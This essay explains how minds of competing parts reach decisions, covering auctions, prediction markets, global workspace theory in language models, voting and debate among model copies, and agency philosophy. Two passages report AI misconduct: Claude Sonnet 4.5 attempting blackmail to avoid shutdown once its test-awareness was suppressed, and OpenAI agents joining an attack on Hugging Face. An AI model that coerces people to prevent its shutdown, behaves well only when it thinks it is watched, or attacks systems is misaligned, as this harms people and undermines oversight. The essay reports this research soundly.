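A part may still gain by promising less than it expects to earn. If it expects a reward of 8 and knows that nobody else will bid more than 5, it does best to bid just over 5 and keep nearly 3. Oesterheld and colleagues say they chose this format mainly for its simplicity, and that a second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid, would work as well. For a single decision, a part with enough wealth could then safely bid the full 8, since it would pay no more than 5.

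Conflicting goals are a harder problem than competing hypotheses, because the hypotheses all earn the same kind of reward. Suppose Alfie and Bettie, the couple with linked brains, hold an auction over whether to sign for the house. If the reward depends on how well the house turns out, they first have to agree on what counts as a good house. If Alfie's reward is a quick decision and Bettie's is a safe one, they need an exchange rate between speed and safety before they can compare bids. An auction can find the part best at getting what the mind wants, but something else has to determine what the mind wants, and Ngo leaves that to a vote.

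The agent is also short-sighted by design. It learns to pick the option with the highest reward for the present decision, regardless of the effect on later ones. Like the procrastinator whose play part won every morning, it could keep making choices that it would have rejected as a long-term plan.

### Betting on what is true

Parts can also compete over beliefs by trading in a prediction market. A share in "it will rain tomorrow" pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. A part that thinks rain is more likely than the price suggests will buy, and one that thinks it less likely will sell. The mind can then treat the price as its own probability of rain.

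Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used such a market in their theory of logical induction, which describes how to assign probabilities to claims, including mathematical ones that nobody has had time to prove or refute. The traders are computer programs. Roughly, the prices count as reasonable if no efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. If prices were inconsistent, for example if those for "rain" and "no rain" added up to 1.1, a trader could sell both for a sure profit, and such trades would push the prices back toward consistency.

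A market price retains some of the minority's opinion. Suppose a mind has ten parts with 1 unit of money each. Nine think that the chance of rain is 90%, and one thinks it is 10%. If all of them bet according to the Kelly rule, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth:

(9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.82

If the tenth part agreed with the others, the price would be 0.90. A mind that cancels a picnic if the chance of rain is above 85% would therefore go ahead with the picnic because the tenth part disagreed. In a vote on whether it will rain, the other nine parts would have outvoted that part.

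The next day changes everyone's wealth. If it rains, the dissenter is left with 0.12, and if all the parts hold the same views about the following day, the price will be 0.89. If it stays dry, the dissenter's wealth rises to 5 and each of the others drops to 0.56. The dissenter then has half the money, and the next price will be 0.50. Each part's wealth changes in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, which is also how the weights shift in Critch's bargain between players with different beliefs. (Traders in logical induction may use any strategy, so their prices need not be this exact average.)

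An observer cannot tell from the price whether any part disagrees, because ten parts that all put the chance of rain at 82% would produce the same price as the nine and the one dissenter. To find out, the observer has to look at the trades or wait for a dry day.

A mind that also uses a market to choose its actions can overlook good plans. In such a market, the parts bet on how well each plan would turn out, and the mind follows the plan with the best price. A bet on a plan can pay out only if the mind carries out the plan, so if the price of a good plan starts too low, the mind never tries it and the parts that were right about it never collect. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a difficulty of this kind as the reason one can't simply combine logical induction with expected utility maximisation. They do not think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomise, although occasional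 random trials would help. In their auction, a part that believes in a neglected plan can outbid the others and have the mind try it.

### One message for the whole brain

According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, the brain contains many specialised processors that work at the same time and mostly in isolation. They handle tasks such as recognising faces and keeping one's balance, and a person is unaware of most of this work. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. The person can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

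Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory, in which information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing amplification. When an image is barely visible, a person either sees it or doesn't, with little in between.

Winning this contest differs from winning an auction because the winning information goes to the other processors, which may use it for quite different purposes, and does not replace their own work. Information that stays out of the workspace can still guide automatic behaviour and may enter a moment later.

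### A workspace in language models

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have looked for a similar structure in its Claude models. These language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined which of these numbers stand for ideas the model could put into words.

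They measured how a tiny change to the numbers *h*ₗ at layer *l* affects the numbers *h*_final at the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts gave them a matrix for each layer:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying the numbers at a layer by this matrix, then applying the model's usual final step, produces a list of words the model is disposed to output now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging picks out ideas the model could express in many contexts, rather than the word it is about to produce in one.

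When the model processed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in two of the models and 54% of the time in a smaller one.

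The same pattern can serve several purposes, as the theory predicts. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across a wider set of subjects and questions, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength.

Space is also limited. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far showed up in the lens at any given point. The patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

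The researchers looked for something like ignition by blending the numbers that represent two countries and putting the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's internal state followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other, and a small change in the mixture could flip it. Even with the most ambiguous mixture, the state tended towards one country in some sentences and the other in the rest, much as a swarm settles on one of two good sites.

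### Losing the workspace without losing all influence

Another experiment shows that information can still control what the model writes after losing its place in the workspace. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed a question about the passage. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

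A tendency can also persist without controlling behavior. In one test, the Claude model Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that was about to be shut down and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, though in most it still refused on ethical grounds. Recognizing the test had helped hold back the tendency but had not removed it.

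These experiments concern pieces of information, such as "Spanish" or "fake", which have no goals, so they do not show that the model contains subagents. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. The models have no clearly separate processors that compete for entry, and information passes through their layers in one direction, whereas signals that loop back are important in the theory. No one yet knows what causes an idea to enter the workspace. The lens can detect only ideas whose name is a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its results. It finds little in the first third of the layers, which may be a fact about the models or a failure of the lens.

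Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses it invited from outside experts. In one of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their comments. They therefore helped shape the research, but they did not independently repeat the experiments.

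### Why a good brain might contain rivals

Biologists and psychologists have attributed many kinds of behaviour to inner conflict, yet such conflict seems worse for an animal than deciding seamlessly. If evolution has shaped a brain for one purpose, one might expect all its parts to work together. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) start from this puzzle in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*.

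Livnat and Pippenger mathematically analyze decision-making structures with limits like those of a real brain. They find that the best possible structure under these limits can contain agents that conflict with one another, even if the whole serves a single purpose. Conflict can therefore arise inside a group they describe as a collective, even when natural selection acts only on the collective and never rewards one part at another's expense.

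This might happen in an animal deciding whether to approach food. One circuit detects only food and pushes the animal forward, more strongly when there is more food. Another detects only danger and pushes the animal back. The stronger push controls the legs. Neither circuit estimates the animal's chances of survival, and the two oppose each other whenever there is food near a predator. If the strengths are well adjusted, the animal may still do as well as one with a single circuit that weighs everything. Such a circuit might need more neurons than the animal can support.

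The result shows only what is possible, so it does not imply that every inner conflict is useful or that human indecision comes from a good design. But it removes one reason to expect evolution to produce a single will at every level of a mind. Finding rival parts in a mind is not enough to conclude that it is badly made, or that its parts evolved to serve separate interests.

Parts can also compete for resources without any of them taking over. Brocas and Carrillo (2012) model a brain in which several systems carry out different tasks at once and draw energy from a limited supply. A coordinator divides the supply, but each system has private information about how much it needs. In their model, the best arrangement caps what each system can get and lowers the cap as the others' demands rise, so a system with a large demand can't leave too little for the rest.

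When each part detects something the others miss, it is useful for a part that loses once to be able to win later. It may be best for the food circuit to prevail on most days. But if it permanently shut off the danger circuit the first time it won, the animal would eventually walk up to a predator.

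## Parallel copies of one AI model

Many AI systems get their parts by running one language model several times on the same task. Unlike an animal's food and danger circuits, which differ because they detect different things, these instances can differ by chance. The model calculates probabilities for the next token and picks one at random according to them, so two instances given the same question may reason differently and reach different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, though some variation usually remains even at a temperature of zero.

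Developers turn the instances' answers into one result in three main ways.

| Method | How it works | What happens to a minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The instances answer separately, and the most common answer wins. | It drops out at the count, and no other instance ever reads it. |
| Discussion | Each instance reads the others' answers and may change its own, usually before a final vote. | Other instances may adopt it, but the one that gave it may abandon it. |
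| Coordinating instance | One instance reads all the answers and writes the result. | It survives if the coordinator accepts it, even against a majority. |

Voting can also discard the reasons behind an answer. In a voting procedure from *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), one prompt removes the explanation from each instance's answer, and another instructs the instances to reply with only the number of their preferred solution.

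An instance that loses a vote normally stops running, so it cannot affect later choices. But new instances can give the same answer, because the model still has the same probability of producing it. If that probability is 40%, five new instances asked the same question will give that answer twice on average.

### When a vote helps

Suppose five instances answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.6 probability of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

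10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

If the five always make the same errors, they are all right or all wrong together, and the probability stays at 0.6.

Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose each instance has a 0.9 probability of being right on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, for an average of 0.6. The majority is right on 99% of the first half but only 16% of the second, which makes 58% overall, slightly worse than a single instance. Voting amplifies whatever answer the model tends to give, so a right answer that the model gives only 30% of the time wins even less often.

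With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a probability above one half. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, consider *N* independent instances and *K* possible answers, and call the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the likeliest wrong one Δ. They prove that if *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

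If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, the formula guarantees that 1,000 instances will collectively choose the right answer at least 99% of the time. The formula overestimates the number needed, and slightly more than a hundred instances would be enough.

Real instances are often far from independent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A single instance was right on 75.1% of them. If the five had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 90%, and the instances would have disagreed on about three quarters. In fact, the vote was right on 76.2%, and the instances disagreed on only 1,048 questions, about a fifth. These figures imply that all five gave the same wrong answer to more than 500 questions, where neither a vote nor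 a coordinator choosing among their answers could have helped. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, which makes shared errors more likely.

### Same goal, different acts

A vote is useful when all the instances should give the same answer, but some tasks require them to act differently. Suppose two instances guard a building with two doors and succeed only if they cover both. They have the same goal and the same information, and they can't communicate. If both follow one fixed rule, such as "take the left door", they go to the same door and fail. If each tosses its own coin to choose a door, they succeed half the time.

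If each of two instances independently takes the left door with probability *q*, they take different doors with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest, at ½, when *q* is ½. Choosing at random works less well with more instances and doors. Five instances that each pick one of five doors at random cover all of them only about 4% of the time. But if somebody numbers the instances and tells each to take the door with its own number, they always succeed, because they now have different inputs.

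Copies of one model can act differently without disagreeing, so different behaviour is weak evidence of disagreement between them. Instances at different doors, for example, can agree about which door matters. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These numbers are little help in judging whether copies of one model disagreed, because the agents had different tasks and started at different times, and the 700 were the vast majority of those active during the attack. The agents also did not all run the same model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, names an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

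### Whether discussion improves on a vote

Discussion between instances became popular after Yilun Du and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way to improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Choi and colleagues compared discussion with a plain vote to find out how much of the improvement comes from the discussion. They used five instances of one model and seven question sets ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows the average accuracy for two small models.

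| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single instance | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Coordinating instance, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Coordinating instance, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting did best on average for both models on these tasks, and accuracy fell as discussions got longer. Much of the difference comes from arithmetic, where Qwen's instances were right 99% of the time when they voted but only 76% after two rounds of discussion. Without the arithmetic questions, voting and two-round discussion tie at about 73% for Qwen, and voting leads by about 2.5 points for Llama.

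The coordinating instance did worse than a single instance working alone. If it had passed on the most common answer, it would have matched the vote, so it must often have replaced a better answer with a worse one. Overruling the majority can also help. On medical questions, Qwen's coordinator was right 81.6% of the time after two rounds, compared with 79.4% for the vote. But the final answer depends on one instance's judgement, and its mistakes do not cancel out as they can in a vote.

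Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. They represent an instance's belief as a count for each possible answer. An instance with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds each to the count for that answer. If each of the five has a 3/5 chance of being right, the counts rise on average to 6 and 4, and the probability is still 3/5.

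In any one discussion the instance may be luckier or unluckier than this, but its expected belief in the right answer does not change:

E[*p*ₜ | beliefs after round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the right answer after round *t*. Such a process is a martingale. The result holds as long as each instance gets input from instances that, on average, assign the right answer the same probability as it does.

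The theory assumes that an instance counts every answer equally, even though discussion is supposed to give good arguments more weight than bad ones. In the experiments, the instances' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

Hao and colleagues tested the value of arguments more directly. On questions where their five instances disagreed, each instance answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Even alone, the instances changed 37% of their answers, so the other participants often don't cause a change of answer during a discussion. The average instance was right on 42.2% of these questions after reconsidering alone and on 45.9% after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

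The final vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time, whether the instances reconsidered their answers alone or after reading each other's reasoning. Reading the others' reasoning led the group to answer 107 questions correctly that it would have missed by reconsidering alone, and to miss another 107 that it would have gotten right. Individual instances can improve without improving the vote, because once three are right, a fourth or fifth right answer doesn't change the result. Reading the others' reasoning also used 57% more tokens.

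In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) found a much larger benefit. Their agents worked on logic puzzles about players who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. The agents discussed one player at a time and voted on each player's role. Voting on roles separately can produce a contradiction, as it can with any linked questions. With four players, the group's answer was completely right 17% of the time before the discussion and 69% afterwards. With eight players, accuracy rose from 3% to 36%.

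Most of these teams mixed different models, so a stronger model could explain the solution to weaker ones. Anyone can check a proposed solution against the players' statements, so an agent with the right answer has a better chance of convincing the rest. However, none of the comparisons had agents reconsider alone for as long as the discussion lasted, so some of the gain may come from thinking longer. Accuracy depended mainly on how well the agents reasoned alone, and diversity helped modestly.

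### Whether a correct minority is talked out of its answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch placed people in groups of actors who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question. Many went along with the group. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, and the results are relevant to whether a minority view survives a discussion long enough to be useful.

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, instances kept their answer in 3,277 cases when they reconsidered alone. In 960 of these cases, the instance switched to another instance's answer when it saw what the others had chosen. Of these switches, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. After an adjustment for how many others shared an instance's first answer, instances gave up a right answer in about 24% of cases. When at least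 one other instance had the right answer, instances with a wrong answer adopted it in 33% of cases.

A lone correct instance has little chance of persuading the others. When Hao and colleagues controlled the answers of the four other participants, an instance was right 5.6% of the time if none of them was right and 14% if one was. Accuracy rose much more with further support, to 61% when two were right and 89% when three were.

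Wu and colleagues similarly found that agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority switched to the right answer in only 3.6% of cases for the weakest model and 34.4% for the strongest. Agents kept a correct minority answer more readily than they corrected a mistaken one, so the dissenter often held out without persuading anyone. Discussions rarely overturned a wrong majority, but of all the changes the researchers tracked, this one was the most strongly linked to a correct final result.

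Allies can make it easier for a model to resist group pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models against seven other participants and varied how many of them agreed with the model. Large models gave in 7.1% of the time without allies, 4.3% with two and 0.3% with four. The smallest models gave in 27.8% of the time without allies and still 25.2% with two, and the rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven were allies. In Asch's experiments, one ally was enough for most people to resist the pressure, whereas small models seem to follow something closer to the number of participants on each side.

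Protecting right answers during a discussion would help a lot. Choi and colleagues tested this by making every instance keep its answer for the remaining rounds once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% for an ordinary discussion and 54% for a vote. But this method requires knowing the right answers in advance. In a practical version, an instance keeps its answer if it matches the majority. That raised the average over all seven sets of questions from 73.3% to 76.3% after two rounds, still slightly below the plain vote. It also does nothing to protect a correct minority.

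Making instances less likely to change their answers is not enough either. Hao and colleagues tested a way to reduce conformity regardless of which answers were right. It reduced harmful and helpful changes alike and did not detectably improve accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) identifies the same gap in earlier research, which offers no way to tell a discussion that exposes errors from one that suppresses a correct minority.

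### What remains after an instance gives in

An instance that adopts the majority's answer may have changed its view or only what it says. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference inside four models using the Jacobian lens, the method behind the workspace findings in Claude. Their questions require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to work out that the country is Spain.

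Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it then read statements from three scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and answered again. Models switched to the wrong answer mostly on other kinds of question, such as the country where somebody was born. The researchers measured how often the original intermediate step, here Spain, was among the 100 words that the lens ranked highest just before the second answer, and how often an unrelated word of the same kind was. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

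| Model | Gave in | Original step still detected after giving in | Gave in with its first answer hidden | Original step detected with its first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

The larger Qwen model gave in more often than the smaller one, so size alone does not make a model independent. Whether an instance can see its own earlier answer may matter more. Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from it raised the share of questions on which it gave in from 8% to 89%. Llama, however, gave in less often when it could not see its first answer.

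The original step was detectable in all four models when their first answers were hidden, and Ni and Zou found a similar result when the models had not answered before. A model can therefore work out the step from the question while stating the majority's answer. An instance may be working out the question again each time it reads it, rather than holding on to an old view.

Dissent of this kind is preserved only if it can still affect a later choice. To test this, the researchers strengthened the pattern for the original step in instances that had given in. The original answer became the most likely in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated pattern. The evidence for the larger model is weaker because the uncertainty ranges for its two figures meet. The intervention had almost no effect in Gemma and Llama. The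 original step also faded over time. In Qwen3.5-4B instances that kept giving in, the measure fell from 86 points in the first round to 54 in the third.

Ni and Zou do not claim that the models believe what the lens detects. They also used the lens in discussions among three copies of each model, to read each copy's favoured answer and count these hidden answers as votes. In the first round, this was no more accurate for any of the four models than counting the stated answers. It did better for Qwen3.6-27B in later rounds, when many copies abandoned right answers for ones that no other copy had given, which the researchers could not explain. An observer may therefore find signs of a minority view in a group that seems unanimous, but has no general reason to trust them over the stated vote.

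### Disagreement within one instance

A single instance can also produce something like a discussion. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and it often includes objections to their own suggestions. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models reason well partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives.

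Kim and colleagues collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models, including close relatives of each. Another language model judged whether each text contained questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them. With length taken into account, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 21 percentage points more likely than its ordinary relative's to contain a change of perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. For QwQ-32B the differences were 38 and 34 points, and its texts were also 29 points more likely to contain a conflict. Kim and colleagues do not report a conflict figure for DeepSeek-R1.

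The judge also tried to identify the voices and their personalities. When one model rewrote a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, the judge found seven voices. One produced new phrasings, and another objected when a phrasing added an idea not in the original. The reasoning models' voices differed more in personality and expertise than the ordinary models' did.

To test whether conversation helps, the researchers took a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and strengthened an internal pattern associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In another experiment, models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting still began to question themselves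 and change perspective.

These experiments make it plausible that conversational reasoning helps, but they do not isolate disagreement as the cause. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work, backtrack and set smaller goals more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that these behaviors accounted for about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. Their statistical model treats the rest as a direct effect, which means only that these behaviors do not explain it.

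The number of voices is uncertain too. The researchers tested the judge on human debates, where they knew who had spoken, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can therefore separate real speakers, but this doesn't show that a text with several apparent voices came from several parts. One person who changes her mind while thinking aloud might produce a similar text.

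Even if the voices are distinct, they take turns in a single text, whereas the parts of a distributed mind are active at the same time. But a rejected suggestion stays in the text that the model reads as it continues, so the model can return to it at any point before it answers.

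## Acting on the decision, and whose act it is

A mind can decide by a vote or a coin toss, but some part still has to carry out the decision, and the parts that lost may be able to stop it. Even if they don't, the act might belong to the whole mind or only to the parts that wanted it.

### Why a loser might break the agreement

Suppose Alice and Bob can't cut their cake, so they toss a coin for it, and Alice wins. Like John or David after an unlucky draw, Bob now has a reason to back out, either by grabbing the cake or by insisting on a second toss. Ngo raises this problem against the idea that parts could toss a coin once to decide which one their merged agent will serve.

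Bob has more reason to keep his word if other cakes are coming. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another, so he can expect nine more. If he accepts today's loss, he gets half of each later cake on average, or 4.5 in all. If he grabs today's cake, he gets 1, but Alice never agrees to a toss again, and without an agreement each of them gets only 0.2 of every later cake. His total is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so he should accept the loss. If the chance of another cake were only 50%, he could expect just one more, and he should grab today's cake, because he would get 1.2 by grabbing it and 0.5 by accepting the loss.

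If one toss decides who gets every cake from now on and Bob loses, keeping his word brings him nothing, however many cakes are coming, while breaking it still brings him 2.8. The losing parts of a mind therefore have a reason to comply if it draws lots for each decision, but not if it draws once for a permanent leader.

### Remedies that keep the parts

A part is also less likely to break an agreement if the others control something it needs. Ngo compares the parts to two people who merge their lives by marrying. If each takes charge of some decisions, they may get in each other's way before they have had time to talk. Alfie could sign for the house on the day that Bettie spends the deposit on a car. A dictator who gave due weight to both their goals would avoid such waste. But if Alfie became the dictator, he would have little reason to keep considering Bettie's goals, so she would be wise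 to refuse him that power. Ngo expects each part to keep some power and accept the inefficiency, much as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition. This is a reason to be cautious about contracts in which parts give up their vetoes, since a part with no power left cannot respond to a breach.

The division of control has to change as the mind's problems change. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that a mind could reorganise its parts from time to time, but he notes that parts would find it hard to trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

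Ngo also considers whether a mind could rely on trust between its earlier and later versions. With no outside enforcer, later versions will sometimes be under great pressure to break promises made by earlier ones, especially if the earlier ones were badly mistaken. The earlier versions usually aren't clever enough to predict whether the later ones will give in. But a version that breaks its predecessors' promises has to wonder why its successors should keep its own. Every version gains if they all honor earlier promises, so Ngo thinks many agents might settle on keeping commitments as the obvious common rule. He adds that this may become easier as a mind grows more capable, because it can often grant its earlier selves' wishes with a small part of its resources.

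Ngo finds a similar idea in updateless decision theory, which starts from the premise that an agent should not want to replace its own way of deciding. As he reads it, the theory's main advice is to respect one's past selves, including hypothetical ones. Bob would then hand over the cake because, before the toss, he would have wanted the result to bind both of them.

Ngo calls all this speculative, and one of the questions he wants to answer is whether such a rule exists. The argument from trust applies only to a version that needs something from its successors and expects them to follow its example. It doesn't apply to a part that gains control once and wants only something it can finish right away, because that part needs nothing from its successors.

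Promises raise another puzzle for parts as closely joined as Alfie and Bettie, who no longer think "I". A part seems to need to know which part it is before it can promise anything. Roelofs imagines two artificial intelligences, Alphex and Betex, that have never thought of themselves as individuals. Alphex wants an assurance that Betex will honour any promises Alphex makes on Betex's behalf, but neither knows which of the two it is. Each can still promise to honour them if it is Betex. Alphex's promise is empty, because Alphex cannot commit Betex to anything, but neither knows whether its own promise is the empty one.

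Roelofs is not sure that Betex's promise is fully valid under these conditions. He compares it to a contract made by a 16-year-old, which has some moral force even if the law does not enforce it. If Betex's promise makes Alphex even slightly more entitled to speak for Betex, Alphex's own promise will be a little less empty the next time they exchange promises. Over many rounds, this could build up to a full commitment.

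### Replacing the parts with a successor

One of Ngo's readers proposed a more drastic remedy called secure joint construction, crediting the original idea to Tim Freeman. It has three steps:

1. Two agents exchange proposals until they agree on a program for making decisions together.
2. They build a new agent that runs this program, and each watches the construction to make sure that the other does not tamper with it.
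3. Both hand all their resources to the new agent and shut down.

At the last step, Alice and Bob might each want to keep their own resources after the other has handed theirs over. They can guard against this when they write the new agent's program. If only one of them hands over resources, the new agent acts exactly as that one would have acted. It carries out the joint program only if both hand everything over. Neither loses anything by going first, and neither can gain from the joint program without contributing.

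The parts could also stay separate. Each could replace itself with a nearly identical agent, built under the other's supervision, whose only new feature is a mechanism that makes it keep agreements. Both versions assume technology that does not exist yet and agents that don't mind being replaced.

Ngo objects that the method works only if the agents' programs contain their goals in a form that others can read. Two explicit utility functions can go into a weighted sum. If an agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching its construction shows which program it runs but not its goals, so there is no utility function to add to the sum.

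He suggests that readable goals have made human mergers easier too. Companies merge readily partly because each comes close to having a simple goal, making money for its shareholders. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because they reduced each country's complex interests to those of its rulers. If a small council controlled a powerful technology, a dictatorship could join in exchange for a seat for its dictator, whereas the citizens of a democracy might not want their current leader to have that much power. These cases also show that a merger that relies on simple goals can leave out people whose interests were hard to summarise.

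An agent can mislead others even when they can read its goals. Suppose Alice falsely claims that she gets very angry without cake and so deserves more of it. She could make the claim true by rebuilding herself to get angry, then invite Bob to inspect the result. A critic replied that the parties should base the merger on what each originally wanted, using records of how each came to be. Ngo doubts that this would work between equals, because agents that are better at detecting lies would face others that are better at telling them. Another reader suggested that agents might learn to show each other their inner workings on condition that both do so.

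If the method works, no loser remains who could break the agreement. Whether dissent survives depends on what the agents build. If the successor maximises a fixed weighted sum of the agents' goals, it includes Bob's old goal, but Bob is no longer there to change his mind and so change its choices. A successor that keeps copies of both agents and draws lots between them would preserve his dissent, but it would also bring back the problem of holding him to the result.

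### One body to act with

All these remedies treat the parts as separate agents that need a reason to cooperate. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, started instead from the need to act. She was replying to Derek Parfit, who held that a person's existence consists only of the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected events. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument but thinks people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents.

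Suppose the two halves of a person's brain disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body then try to do different things, and neither half achieves anything. Because the halves share one body, they have to resolve their disagreement.

A second reason comes from what it is like to deliberate. Someone trying to decide takes herself to be choosing among her desires for reasons, according to a principle she regards as her own. Even if her strongest desire always wins, she does not wait to see which one that is. Korsgaard thinks this need for a point of view from which to choose makes the person one agent, without any separate self behind her desires.

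The same reasoning applies to present and future selves. Most of what people care about takes time, so anyone who chooses a career or a friend already identifies with her own future. Anyone who asks why the present self should cooperate with later ones assumes that it has reasons independent of theirs. Korsgaard denies that the idea of a merely present self has a clear meaning when we think of a person as an agent. If she is right, a mind that has plans already counts on its later versions before Ngo's question about keeping faith over time can arise.

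The argument from having one body does not show that a person has a single will. Korsgaard writes that the halves of the brain must come to a unanimous decision, but to avoid paralysis they only need to give the body one consistent set of orders at a time. They could do this by drawing lots, or one half could always overpower the other. They also need to resolve only the orders that clash, since a person can tap a foot and read a book without first deciding which matters more.

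### A fight or a constitution

Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two models of the soul. In the Combat Model, which she attributes to David Hume, reason and passion are independent forces that struggle for control. In the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different roles in producing an act, and conflicts between them are settled by a procedure that belongs to the whole. On this model, an act is a person's own because it comes from her constitution, and therefore from her as a whole, rather than from some force at work in her.

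Garnett's *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011) explains the idea with a political example. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, only the pundit has made the demand, but if Canada's foreign minister does, Canada has made it, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the country. In the same way, reason speaks for a person because her inner constitution gives it the task of approving or rejecting what her desires propose, not because it overpowers them.

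Suppose Alfie and Bettie do not sign for the house. In one version, Bettie holds Alfie's hand away from the pen until the offer expires. In the other, they have agreed that whoever knows more about a building decides whether to buy it, and Bettie, who knows more about this one, decides against it. An outsider sees an unsigned contract either way. On the Constitutional Model, only the second refusal is an act of the couple, while the first is something Bettie did to Alfie.

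Alfie may be equally sure in both versions that they should have signed. The refusal is the couple's own only if the rule binds him, but he does not have to change his mind. If he learns enough about the next building, that decision will be his. The Constitutional Model therefore allows dissent to continue after a decision, just as a law is an act of the state even if the opposition voted against it and will vote again next year.

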